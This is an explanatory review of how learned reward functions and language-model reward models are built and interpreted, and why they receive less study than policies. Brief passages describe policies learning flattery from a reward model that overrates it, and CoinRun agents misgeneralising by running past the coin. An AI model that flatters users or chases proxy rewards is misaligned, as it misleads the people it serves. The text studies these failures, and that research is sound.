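# Interpreting Learned Reward Functions, and Why Reward Models Are Studied Less Than Policies

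## Learned reward functions and the tools for interpreting them

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, such as a robot's movement, a move in a game, or a language model's answer. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a separate system, called the policy, to act in ways that earn high numbers. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game in a line or two, but nobody can do that for "a helpful answer to a medical question". Engineers instead train a neural network, called a reward model, on human judgements or demonstrations and use its output as the reward. Interpreting a reward model means finding out what kinds of behaviour it scores highly and how it arrives at the score.

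### States, actions, rewards and returns

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70, off otherwise"; in general, it gives each action a probability. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole run, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. If the room passes through 65, 67, 69, 70 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the return is 3. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the return for the same run is about 2.2.

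The thermostat's reward function scores temperatures, and the policy determines how to reach them. The function has no term for fuel, so a policy that burns twice as much gas to produce the same temperatures earns the same return. Anyone can spot that omission by reading the rule, but a reward model with billions of parameters has no readable rule.

### Learning a reward from people

Most tasks of interest are harder to specify than a room temperature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function.

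One alternative is to infer the reward from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from observed behaviour and finding a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. A typical algorithm starts with some expert trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) and a guess at the reward. It trains a policy on the guess, compares that policy with the expert, changes the reward so that the expert scores higher than the policy, and repeats. Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, so the method takes a lot of computation.

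Inverse reinforcement learning also has a logical difficulty, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents as one response, assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(w·f(τ)), where f(τ) lists measurable features of the trajectory and w holds the weight of each feature in the reward. The algorithm picks the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most likely.

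People cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move, but they can recognise good movement. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare examples of behaviour. A policy acted in a simulated robotics task or an Atari game while contractors watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each step so that the preferred clips had higher totals, and the policy trained on these predicted rewards as they improved. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers had no obvious reward function.

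### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Applied to language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The state is a prompt x, the action is a complete answer y, and the episode normally ends there, with one reward for the whole answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

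The method has three steps. First, labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used pairs of answers from these rankings, covering 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict which answer a labeller would prefer. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than labellers scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring answers more likely.

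Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But their judgements were noisy, and two labellers agreed on which answer in a pair was better about 73 percent of the time. In a separate check, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72 percent of the time, and the choices of other labellers 70 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

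### From comparisons to a score

A labeller supplies an order, and the reward model has to output a number. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

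Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)).

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27, the loss rises to 1.31, and the gradient on the scores is nearly three times as large. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, not their overall level, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by adding a constant that made the average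 score of the labellers' own demonstrations zero.

The network that produces these scores is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model turns a text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. An ordinary model multiplies the final activation h by a large matrix to get one number for every token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, engineers remove that matrix and put a single weight vector w_r and a constant b in its place:

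r = w_r·h + b.

This is the reward head. It usually reads the activation at the last token, when the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. The head is tiny compared with the rest of the network. Nadaf (2026) works with the open model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models. In that model, w_r has 4,096 entries, and the network that computes h has about 8 billion parameters. The last operation is therefore simple enough to check by hand, and nearly all the difficulty is in interpreting h.

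### The implicit reward

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble its training data, and a policy under pressure to score highly can drift away from them. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for leaving a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. The policy maximises its expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution, from which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start:

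π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the formula is often shortened to π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 2 and 1, the best policy at β = 1 gives them 0.73 and 0.27. At β = 0.1, it gives the higher-reward answer more than 0.9999. A small β thus turns a modest difference in reward into near-certainty about what the policy writes, even when the difference comes from an error in the reward.

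The formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) = β·log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. This is the implicit reward: the reward that would explain the difference between the two policies. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of the two answers are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as the original rewards did. The original level is lost.

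Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The term c(x) cancels, and what remains contains nothing but probabilities from the policy and its reference:

loss = −log σ(β·log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β·log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this loss directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This leaves no reward model to inspect, but the trained model and its reference model together still define a reward function.

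In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to any pair of language models, even when neither descends from the other. They treat the second model as if it were the first model fine-tuned on some reward, and compute that reward. Raw log-ratios work poorly here because two models can assign wildly different tiny probabilities to an answer that neither is likely to write. They therefore weight each log-ratio by the average probability that the two models give the answer. (Unlike the usual notation, theirs writes the optimum with exp(β·r), so a large β means a weak penalty.) For a model trained with RLHF, the implicit reward matches the training reward only to the extent that training reached the optimum.

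### Other reward signals

Developers also use rewards that do not come from a scalar head. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique or a verdict. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that this format has grown more popular with the rise of reasoning models. A rubric grader is a language model that marks an answer against a list of criteria specific to the prompt. An automatic checker applies a fixed rule or a tool, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem against the known solution or by running a program against tests.

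Any of these can score the whole answer (an outcome reward) or each step of the reasoning (a process reward), and one training run can combine several of these reward types. Lambert describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 at length on problems with checkable answers, then added preference-based reward models to the checkers in the final stage.

### Tools for interpretation

Suppose a researcher suspects that a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, whether or not they are better. Several tools can help test this, and they provide different kinds of evidence.

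A saliency map shows which parts of an input the score is most sensitive to. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each part of the input. Occlusion maps, a variant for images, blur one region at a time and measure how much the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactuals to test them.

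A counterfactual is an input that differs from another in one chosen respect. For example, a researcher might add two sentences that add no information to an answer, then score it again. If the score goes up, the extra sentences caused the increase, but the researcher needs to test more variants to tell whether the cause was length or something else about those sentences.

The remaining tools are used on activations. A linear probe is a linear model that a researcher trains to predict some property, here the length of the answer, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the reward model's score may not depend on it.

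A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, h ≈ Σ f_i·d_i plus a constant, where d_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength on a given text. Researchers try to name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. In a reward model, the product w_r·d_i gives the amount that one unit of the feature adds directly to the score. Nadaf's library includes this calculation, which does not require running the model on any text.

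Attribution divides one score among the parts of the network. The final activation is a sum of contributions from the components in each layer, so the score is also a sum, with one share per component. If w_r = (1, −2) and two components contribute (2, 0) and (1, 1), their shares are 2 and −1, and the score is 1 before the constant b.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two answers, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures how much the score changes. Preference data suit this method well because each pair already contains two answers to the same prompt. The results can disagree with attribution. A component can contribute a large share of the score, yet changing it can have little effect because later components compensate. Nadaf therefore warns against reading a contribution as a cause.

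An example that Michaud and colleagues adapt from earlier work shows why it is useful to interpret learned reward functions. A system learns a reward for driving by observing human drivers. Whenever a driver brakes, an indicator lights up on the dashboard, and the learned reward function comes to give positive reward for braking when the indicator is on. The light is a spurious feature, because it accompanies good braking in the data but doesn't make the braking good. More recordings from the same cars would not expose the mistake, since the light and the braking coincide in all of them. Exposing it requires either a car with a broken indicator or an examination of what the function computes. Interpretation is meant to establish which properties of behaviour the function rewards and whether it would still reward them in new situations.

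## Why reward models are studied less than policies

Researchers began interpreting policies well before they began interpreting reward functions. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to a reward function. Several methods for policies already existed. Greydanus and colleagues had used occlusion maps to find the parts of the screen that mattered to policies in Atari games. Rupprecht and colleagues had trained a generative model to produce images of game states in which a policy was most or least likely to take a given action. For reward functions, the closest earlier work that Michaud and colleagues knew of was a 2019 method by Russell and Santos, who fitted decision trees to a reward function and then explained the trees. Michaud and colleagues examined the network itself because a simplified copy can omit faults that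 matter for safety.

### The size of the gap

Four years later, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, found few attempts to interpret reward functions, and only that one for rewards learned by deep networks. Their count was a little strict, since Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, had also listed a method by Jenner and Gleave that turns a learned reward function into a simpler, equivalent one before plotting it. But all the earlier work on the 2023 list came from conventional reinforcement learning, in settings such as grid worlds and games.

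Interpreting language reward models was at that point still a suggestion for future research. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations), published a set of open problems, *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*. One problem in a public copy of the list, *RL Interpretability*, is whether anyone can "get any traction" on the reward model that CarperAI, an open-source group, had used for RLHF.

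Researchers continued to make this complaint as reward models spread. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that there was little literature on the properties of reward models. In January 2026, Christian and colleagues still found that reward models had received less attention than language models, though they added that this had recently begun to change. In April 2026, Nadaf called external tests of reward models, such as benchmarks and studies of length bias, "a mature cottage industry", but described studies of what happens inside the network as "almost non-existent".

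Review articles also suggest that reward models are studied less. Wu gives the interpretability of reward models one paragraph in a long survey and calls it an open challenge. He describes two recent remedies: reward models that give separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and generative ones that write out their reasons. Both are new designs, so neither helps someone who already has an ordinary reward model and wants to know what it rewards. Another survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has a four-sentence section on interpretable representations.

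The reverse check is to look at reviews of interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability for AI safety in fifteen chapters and about 128 pages, and no heading in its table of contents names reward models. This is weak evidence, since most of the review is organized by method and a method can apply to any network. Still, the headings include Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, an unusual architecture, and three separate case studies of induction heads, a small circuit that language models use to continue repeated patterns.

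There appears to be no published count of interpretability papers by the type of model they examine, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. By a rough count, the studies of learned rewards named above averaged about one a year from 2019 to 2024. At least twelve appeared between June 2025 and September 2026, eight of them in 2026.

Besides the two papers by Christian and colleagues and Nadaf's library, the twelve include three 2025 papers that use sparse autoencoders. *SAFER* describes a search for safety-related features inside reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* and *SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, present new reward models built on such features.

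The remaining six try to repair reward models as well as understand them. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses autoencoder features that respond to formatting, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses autoencoder features to detect unstable preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes a direction that encodes a bias from the activations. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works with individual neurons that track a bias, and *BiasReducer* (2026) works with the weights of the reward head. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generates plain-language explanations and uses them to build training data that counters the biases it finds. Much of the growth is therefore in repairing faults that researchers already suspected, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

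By April 2026, then, "almost non-existent" was too strong. The claim that reward models get less attention than policies is safer. The tally doesn't refute it, because research on the insides of language models also grew over the same years.

### Proposed causes

Christian and colleagues gave a practical explanation in 2025: researchers had few reward models to study. They wrote that no major industrial or nonprofit lab had openly released one, although Meta, Mistral and Google had released language models in 2023 and 2024. This was not literally true, since NVIDIA had published the weights of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in June 2024, and Nadaf lists it among production reward models. But its size made it inconvenient to study. At two bytes each, its 340 billion parameters take up 680 gigabytes, and Nadaf ran his experiments on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

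NVIDIA was also an exception. The ten models that Christian and colleagues studied had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Three came from Skywork, and the others from small teams and individual developers. All ten started from Meta's Llama 3 family or Google's Gemma 2. So outsiders could study reward models that other outsiders had made, but not the ones Meta and Google had used to train their own chat models. The counterexample doesn't refute this narrower claim, which matters more for safety.

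RewardBench (2024), the first benchmark and public leaderboard for reward models, made it easier for researchers to find both models to study and data to test them on. It collects pairs of answers from existing datasets on chat, reasoning and safety, and measures how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Christian and colleagues chose their ten models from its leaderboard, and Nadaf took about 695 pairs from it to test each of his two models. In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues say reward models have recently received more attention because of open reward models, public benchmarks and a larger supply of preference data.

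However, a scarcity of reward models can't explain why they were studied less before then. Michaud and colleagues trained their own reward networks on Atari games and on grid worlds of 11 by 11 pixels. Others could have done the same without a lab's permission, but four years later Wehner and colleagues could find no work that built on theirs. For language models, Nanda's list had already pointed to a specific reward model in 2023.

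A second explanation is that reward models are seen as less important. Christian and colleagues say that developers typically treat them as "disposable intermediaries". Users talk to the policy, and the reward model is no longer needed once the policy is trained. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impression of people in the field, and nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose one subject over the other. It also describes only one way of using a reward model. Wu covers several methods in which the reward model is still used after training. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one that the user sees. Errors in the scores then affect the user with no further training in between.

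Nadaf attributes the smaller amount of research on reward models to the available tools. Mechanistic interpretability developed around language models, and several of its standard methods end by applying the matrix that turns an activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest of these, the logit lens, multiplies the activation at an intermediate layer by that matrix, as if the network ended there. This gives a ranking of tokens at each layer, which lets a researcher follow how the network's prediction forms. A reward model has no such matrix, so the logit lens doesn't work on it. TransformerLens, a widely used software library, has the matrix built into its main functions, and Nadaf had to write his own code for recording activations.

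His replacement is to multiply the intermediate activation by the weight vector of the reward head:

provisional score at layer ℓ = w_r·h^(ℓ) + b.

He then argues that reward models are in several respects easier to analyse than language models. A reward model has one output to explain, while a language model has about 50,000. The reward head fixes the direction to measure along in advance. Preference data supply the pairs for activation patching, which researchers studying ordinary language models have to construct.

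A logit lens returns readable words, but the version for reward models returns only a number. From that number, a researcher can see how strongly the score is forming at a layer, but not what subject matter is involved. Some reward models also lack a single reward direction. ArmoRM, one of the two models Nadaf studied, has 19 objectives and weighs them differently for each prompt, so his library uses the average of the 19 directions when it needs just one.

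Not all the standard tools depend on the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder, for example, needs no output matrix. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports autoencoders trained on a reward model with 7 billion parameters. (A comment on the post calls the features "very superficial" and gives a penalty for web addresses as an example, though this may be a criticism of the reward model more than of the method.) *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used SAELens, a general-purpose library, to train autoencoders with 16,384 features on about 16 million tokens. The probes in *One Bias After Another* are simpler still. Each takes the average final-layer activation of texts with some property and subtracts the average for texts without it. A shortage of ready-made software probably slowed this research but didn't prevent it.

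Reward models are also studied less because researchers commonly evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Michaud and colleagues noted this in 2020, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still offered it in 2025 as an alternative to interpreting the reward. Wu describes a benchmark, PPE, that standardizes this method and rates a reward model by the language models trained with it. People ultimately care about the policy's behaviour, so someone who has a working policy or a good benchmark score has little reason to examine the reward model itself. RewardBench made direct tests of reward models common, but it also reports the results as a summary number.

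Finally, direct preference optimisation and automatic checkers are a poor explanation for the neglect, even though they need no separate reward model and so appear to leave less to study. Reward models were already studied less than policies in 2020, three years before direct preference optimisation, and research on them sped up in 2025, when both alternatives were already popular. A policy trained by direct preference optimisation also still defines an implicit reward that researchers can compute.

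The habit of judging a reward by its policy is the cause that fits the whole period, because it was common in work on games and robots before language reward models existed. The shortage of reward models fits the language work from 2022 to 2024 well, and the best evidence for it is the surge after RewardBench. It is hard to tell whether the practice of discarding reward models is a separate cause, because a developer who looks only at the policy will naturally throw the reward model away. All of this is inference from dates and from what researchers say about their own field, and a survey of people who chose to work on policies could overturn it.

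### Whether the reward is the right thing to study

Researchers might also have good reasons to prefer studying policies. They disagree about whether a reward function reveals anything that the policy doesn't, and whether the policy has to follow the reward function.

Michaud and colleagues argue that rewards may be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport, but he can't predict any of the turns, which depend on every street and traffic light on the way. Michaud and colleagues expect the difference in complexity between goals and behavior to grow, because policies could quickly become more complex as they become more capable. Human objectives are too complicated to write down by hand, but their complexity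 should stay constant or rise slowly. An auditor with limited time would then learn more from the reward than from the policy.

They also argue that examining the reward function helps diagnose failures. If the egg-scrambling robot from the previous section drops the egg on the floor, the learned reward may be wrong and give points for dropped eggs, or the reward may be right and the training algorithm may have failed to find a policy that earns it. The two faults need different repairs. Researchers can't tell which one occurred from a video of the robot, but they can by comparing the reward function's scores for a dropped egg and a scrambled one. They can also do this before training any policy, which takes fewer resources and, for a powerful system, is safer than finding out afterwards.

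Another argument for studying reward functions is that they transfer better than policies. Wehner and colleagues cite Abbeel and Ng's work on learning from demonstrations, which describes the reward function as the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For example, the goal "scramble the egg" still applies in a new kitchen, where a policy for the old kitchen may be useless. For language models, Christian and colleagues argue that a reward model encodes values more directly than the policy does, because training also keeps the policy close to its reference model and teaches it to refuse certain requests. When they asked fine-tuned language models for the greatest thing ever in one word, common words such as "The" and "A" crowded out informative ones among the most probable first tokens. Reward model scores had less of this problem, though the researchers note that differently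 worded prompts might have narrowed the gap.

The argument from simplicity is weaker for learned reward functions than for the objectives people have in mind, such as "get to the airport". A learned reward function is a network that approximates such an objective, and it can be as large as the policy. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, for example, began as a language model of the same size. Training doesn't require the network to compute the score in a simple way, and Michaud and colleagues themselves found networks that used unexpected shortcuts in very simple environments. The output is still simple, however, and a single score per answer is easier to test than open-ended behaviour.

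The passenger's prediction in the illustration also depends on the friend wanting to reach the airport and knowing how to drive. If the friend wanted to go somewhere else, knowing what he had been asked to do would not help the passenger predict where he would go.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, pressed this point in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that people wrongly imagine a trained policy as something that wants reward. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the reward enters through one update rule:

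change in θ = α·R·∇_θ log π(a|s).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size, and R for the reward that followed action a in state s. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward only scales it. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action, but it doesn't write a description of the reward function into the policy, which may end up with no representation of reward at all. Only the rewards for actions the policy tried affect the policy.

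In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The reward function was correct throughout, so even a perfect interpretation of it would have revealed nothing wrong. The spurious feature was in the policy, rather than in the learned reward as in the driving example, and could be found only by studying the policy. In a list of problems reproduced in *RL Interpretability*, Nanda suggests such a study, which would build on earlier work interpreting the policy's vision to see whether one could predict the misgeneralisation.

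The objection holds against anyone who would interpret the reward model but not the policy. Nadaf comes close to that position when he writes that an optimised policy inherits the reward model's wrong preferences "exactly". Michaud and colleagues, however, say that interpreting policies remains important because it reveals failures of optimisation. In CoinRun, it also reveals failures of generalisation.

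But Turner's argument concerns what a policy pursues, and a bad reward can do damage even if the policy doesn't pursue it. If a reward model scores flattery too highly, the update rule strengthens flattery each time the policy produces it, whether or not the finished policy represents the score. On prompts that resemble the training data, thorough training should move the policy towards the optimum π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), so errors in r affect what it writes. This isn't guaranteed far from the training data, so the policy's behavior there has to be studied directly. The objection is much weaker for best-of-N sampling, because the reward model's scores determine the final output and no policy has to learn from them.

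Researchers can also try to measure how much of the reward a policy has taken on. *Early Experiments in Reward Model Interpretation* was a first attempt, on language models with 70 and 410 million parameters, and Marks and colleagues later tried to do the same for small language models. In their clearest test, the true reward is a formula based on a lexicon in which ten annotators had rated each word from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for a text is the sum of its words' average ratings, divided by five and capped at 10 in either direction. They trained a language model to continue film reviews under this reward. They then gave it sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" were from those for "okay".

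They used these distances to train a probe that estimates the feedback implied by the model's activations for any word, then compared the estimate with the word's rating in the lexicon. If the lexicon rates "precious" as positive but the probe's estimate is negative, the policy has learned something other than the reward. The probe takes the output of sparse autoencoders as input, so researchers can see which features the estimate depends on.

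The measure is indirect. A language model distinguishes "great" from "awful" before it has received any reward, so a large distance may reflect ordinary knowledge of English. The researchers also choose which sentence counts as positive, and that choice determines the sign of the distance. If a reward model replaced the lexicon, a mismatch between policy and reward would be weak evidence about human preferences unless someone had checked what the reward model scores highly.

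## Theory: when two reward functions ask for the same behaviour

Two reward functions can give very different scores to every step of a task and still make the same policy optimal. Someone who checks a reward model by looking only at its scores may therefore see a fault that doesn't exist.

### Potential shaping

Suppose an agent starts in state A and moves to state B. From B it can stay where it is or enter the goal G, which ends the episode. The reward R is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Now give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and define a new reward for the step from s to s' by action a:

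R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This change is potential shaping. With Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = Φ(G) = 0, it has the following effect:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9·5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 1 + 0.9·0 − 5 = −4 |
| Staying at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9·5 − 5 = −0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards favour the same behaviour, although those in the shaped column appear to encourage the agent to approach the goal but never reach it. The return from A is 0 + 0.9·1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9·(−4) = 0.9 under the shaped one. At B, entering G originally earns 1 and staying for ever earns 0. After shaping, entering G earns −4 and staying for ever earns −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, so entering G is better by 1 in both cases.

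The potentials cancel along the path. The agent receives the discounted potential of B when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole episode, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and no action can change the start state s₀. This requires any state that ends the episode to have a potential of zero. If Φ(G) were −5, entering G would give a reward of −8.5, and the agent would do better to stay at B.

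Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. They were interested in training, where designers add hints to a reward to speed up learning and the hints sometimes backfire. Suppose a designer gives the agent 0.5 every time it moves from A to B, and the agent can also walk back. Going back and forth for ever earns about 2.6, while going straight to G earns 1.4. With potential shaping, moving from A to B earns 4.5 and walking back earns −5, so the round trip earns 4.5 − 0.9·5 = 0 after discounting.

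Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential shaping. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every step is a form of potential shaping, so the sign of a single reward has no meaning by itself. In a task that can end, adding a constant can change the optimal policy. An extra 1 per step would make staying at B for ever worth 10, while entering G would be worth 2.

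### What the data leave undetermined

Many equivalent reward functions often fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns is partly accidental. Ng and Russell's degeneracy problem was an early example. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data of several kinds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

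Their results involve another transformation, S'-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the reward could be 1 for both, or 2 for one and 0 for the other. The transformation also allows any reward for steps that can't happen.

| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
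|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors, with costly errors rarer | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Exact returns of complete episodes | Potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and rewards for unreachable steps |
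| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps only |

Comparisons of fragments determine so much because a fragment can start and stop anywhere. A labeller judging by the original reward prefers the step from B to G over the step from A to B, and one judging by the shaped reward prefers the opposite. Complete episodes from A can't distinguish the two rewards, because both give the same return. The short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to contractors were fragments in this sense. Comparing clips of equal length still can't determine whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, because it would change both totals by the same amount.

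Noisy comparisons can contain more information about reward than perfect ones. A labeller who never makes mistakes reveals only which fragment is better. If the labeller's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a preference that holds 73 percent of the time implies a reward gap of 1, and one that holds 88 percent of the time implies a gap of 2. But Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends on the exact form of the noise. People's errors don't follow a formula, so the sizes of the gaps in a real reward model are less certain than their signs.

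Ambiguity does no harm when all the candidate reward functions lead to the same result. Most of these sources are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception if outcomes are uncertain, because we can know how someone ranks three outcomes without knowing whether they would take the second for certain over a coin toss between the first and the third.

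A new environment is a much harder case. Suppose that pressing a button always opens a door in training, but sometimes sets off an alarm in deployment. No demonstration depended on the reward for setting off the alarm, so the learned function can assign it any value. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: if the data leave S'-redistribution undetermined, the expected reward of an action can take any value wherever its outcome probabilities differ from those in training. The result requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as the action. It also weakens the previous section's argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because a reward learned from demonstrations in one environment is not guaranteed to transfer well, even if the task's true reward would.

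### The offset of a language reward model

As explained earlier, comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine only the differences between scores. Each prompt x can therefore have its own offset c(x), which shifts the scores of all its answers equally:

r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formally proves that this shift leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so no number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine c(x). The same kind of term cancels in direct preference optimisation.

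When a reward model scores whole answers, potential shaping can only add a term c(x) that depends on the prompt x alone. The prompt is the start state, the answer is the single action, and the episode then ends in a state with a potential of zero. Shaping therefore subtracts the prompt's potential, Φ(x), from the reward, so c(x) = −Φ(x).

Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 7 and 6, and two answers to a request for a recipe 2 and −3. Scores can't be compared across the two prompts, because a model that gave the medical answers −3 and −4 would fit the data equally well. The gap between two answers to the same prompt can be interpreted, with the caution about noise above. The model predicts that the higher-scoring answer will be preferred 73 percent of the time for the medical pair and over 99 percent of the time for the recipe pair. The trained network still outputs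 some offset for each prompt, but this comes from the starting weights and the course of training, not from labellers' judgements.

The offset has no effect on the optimal policy in RLHF, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. It matters if someone discards all answers below a fixed score, compares average scores between topics, or reads a score as the chance that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that turning scores into usable probabilities takes a separate calibration step. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses, would constrain the offsets relative to each other, but labellers would have to make odd judgements, such as whether a good recipe is better than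 a mediocre diagnosis.

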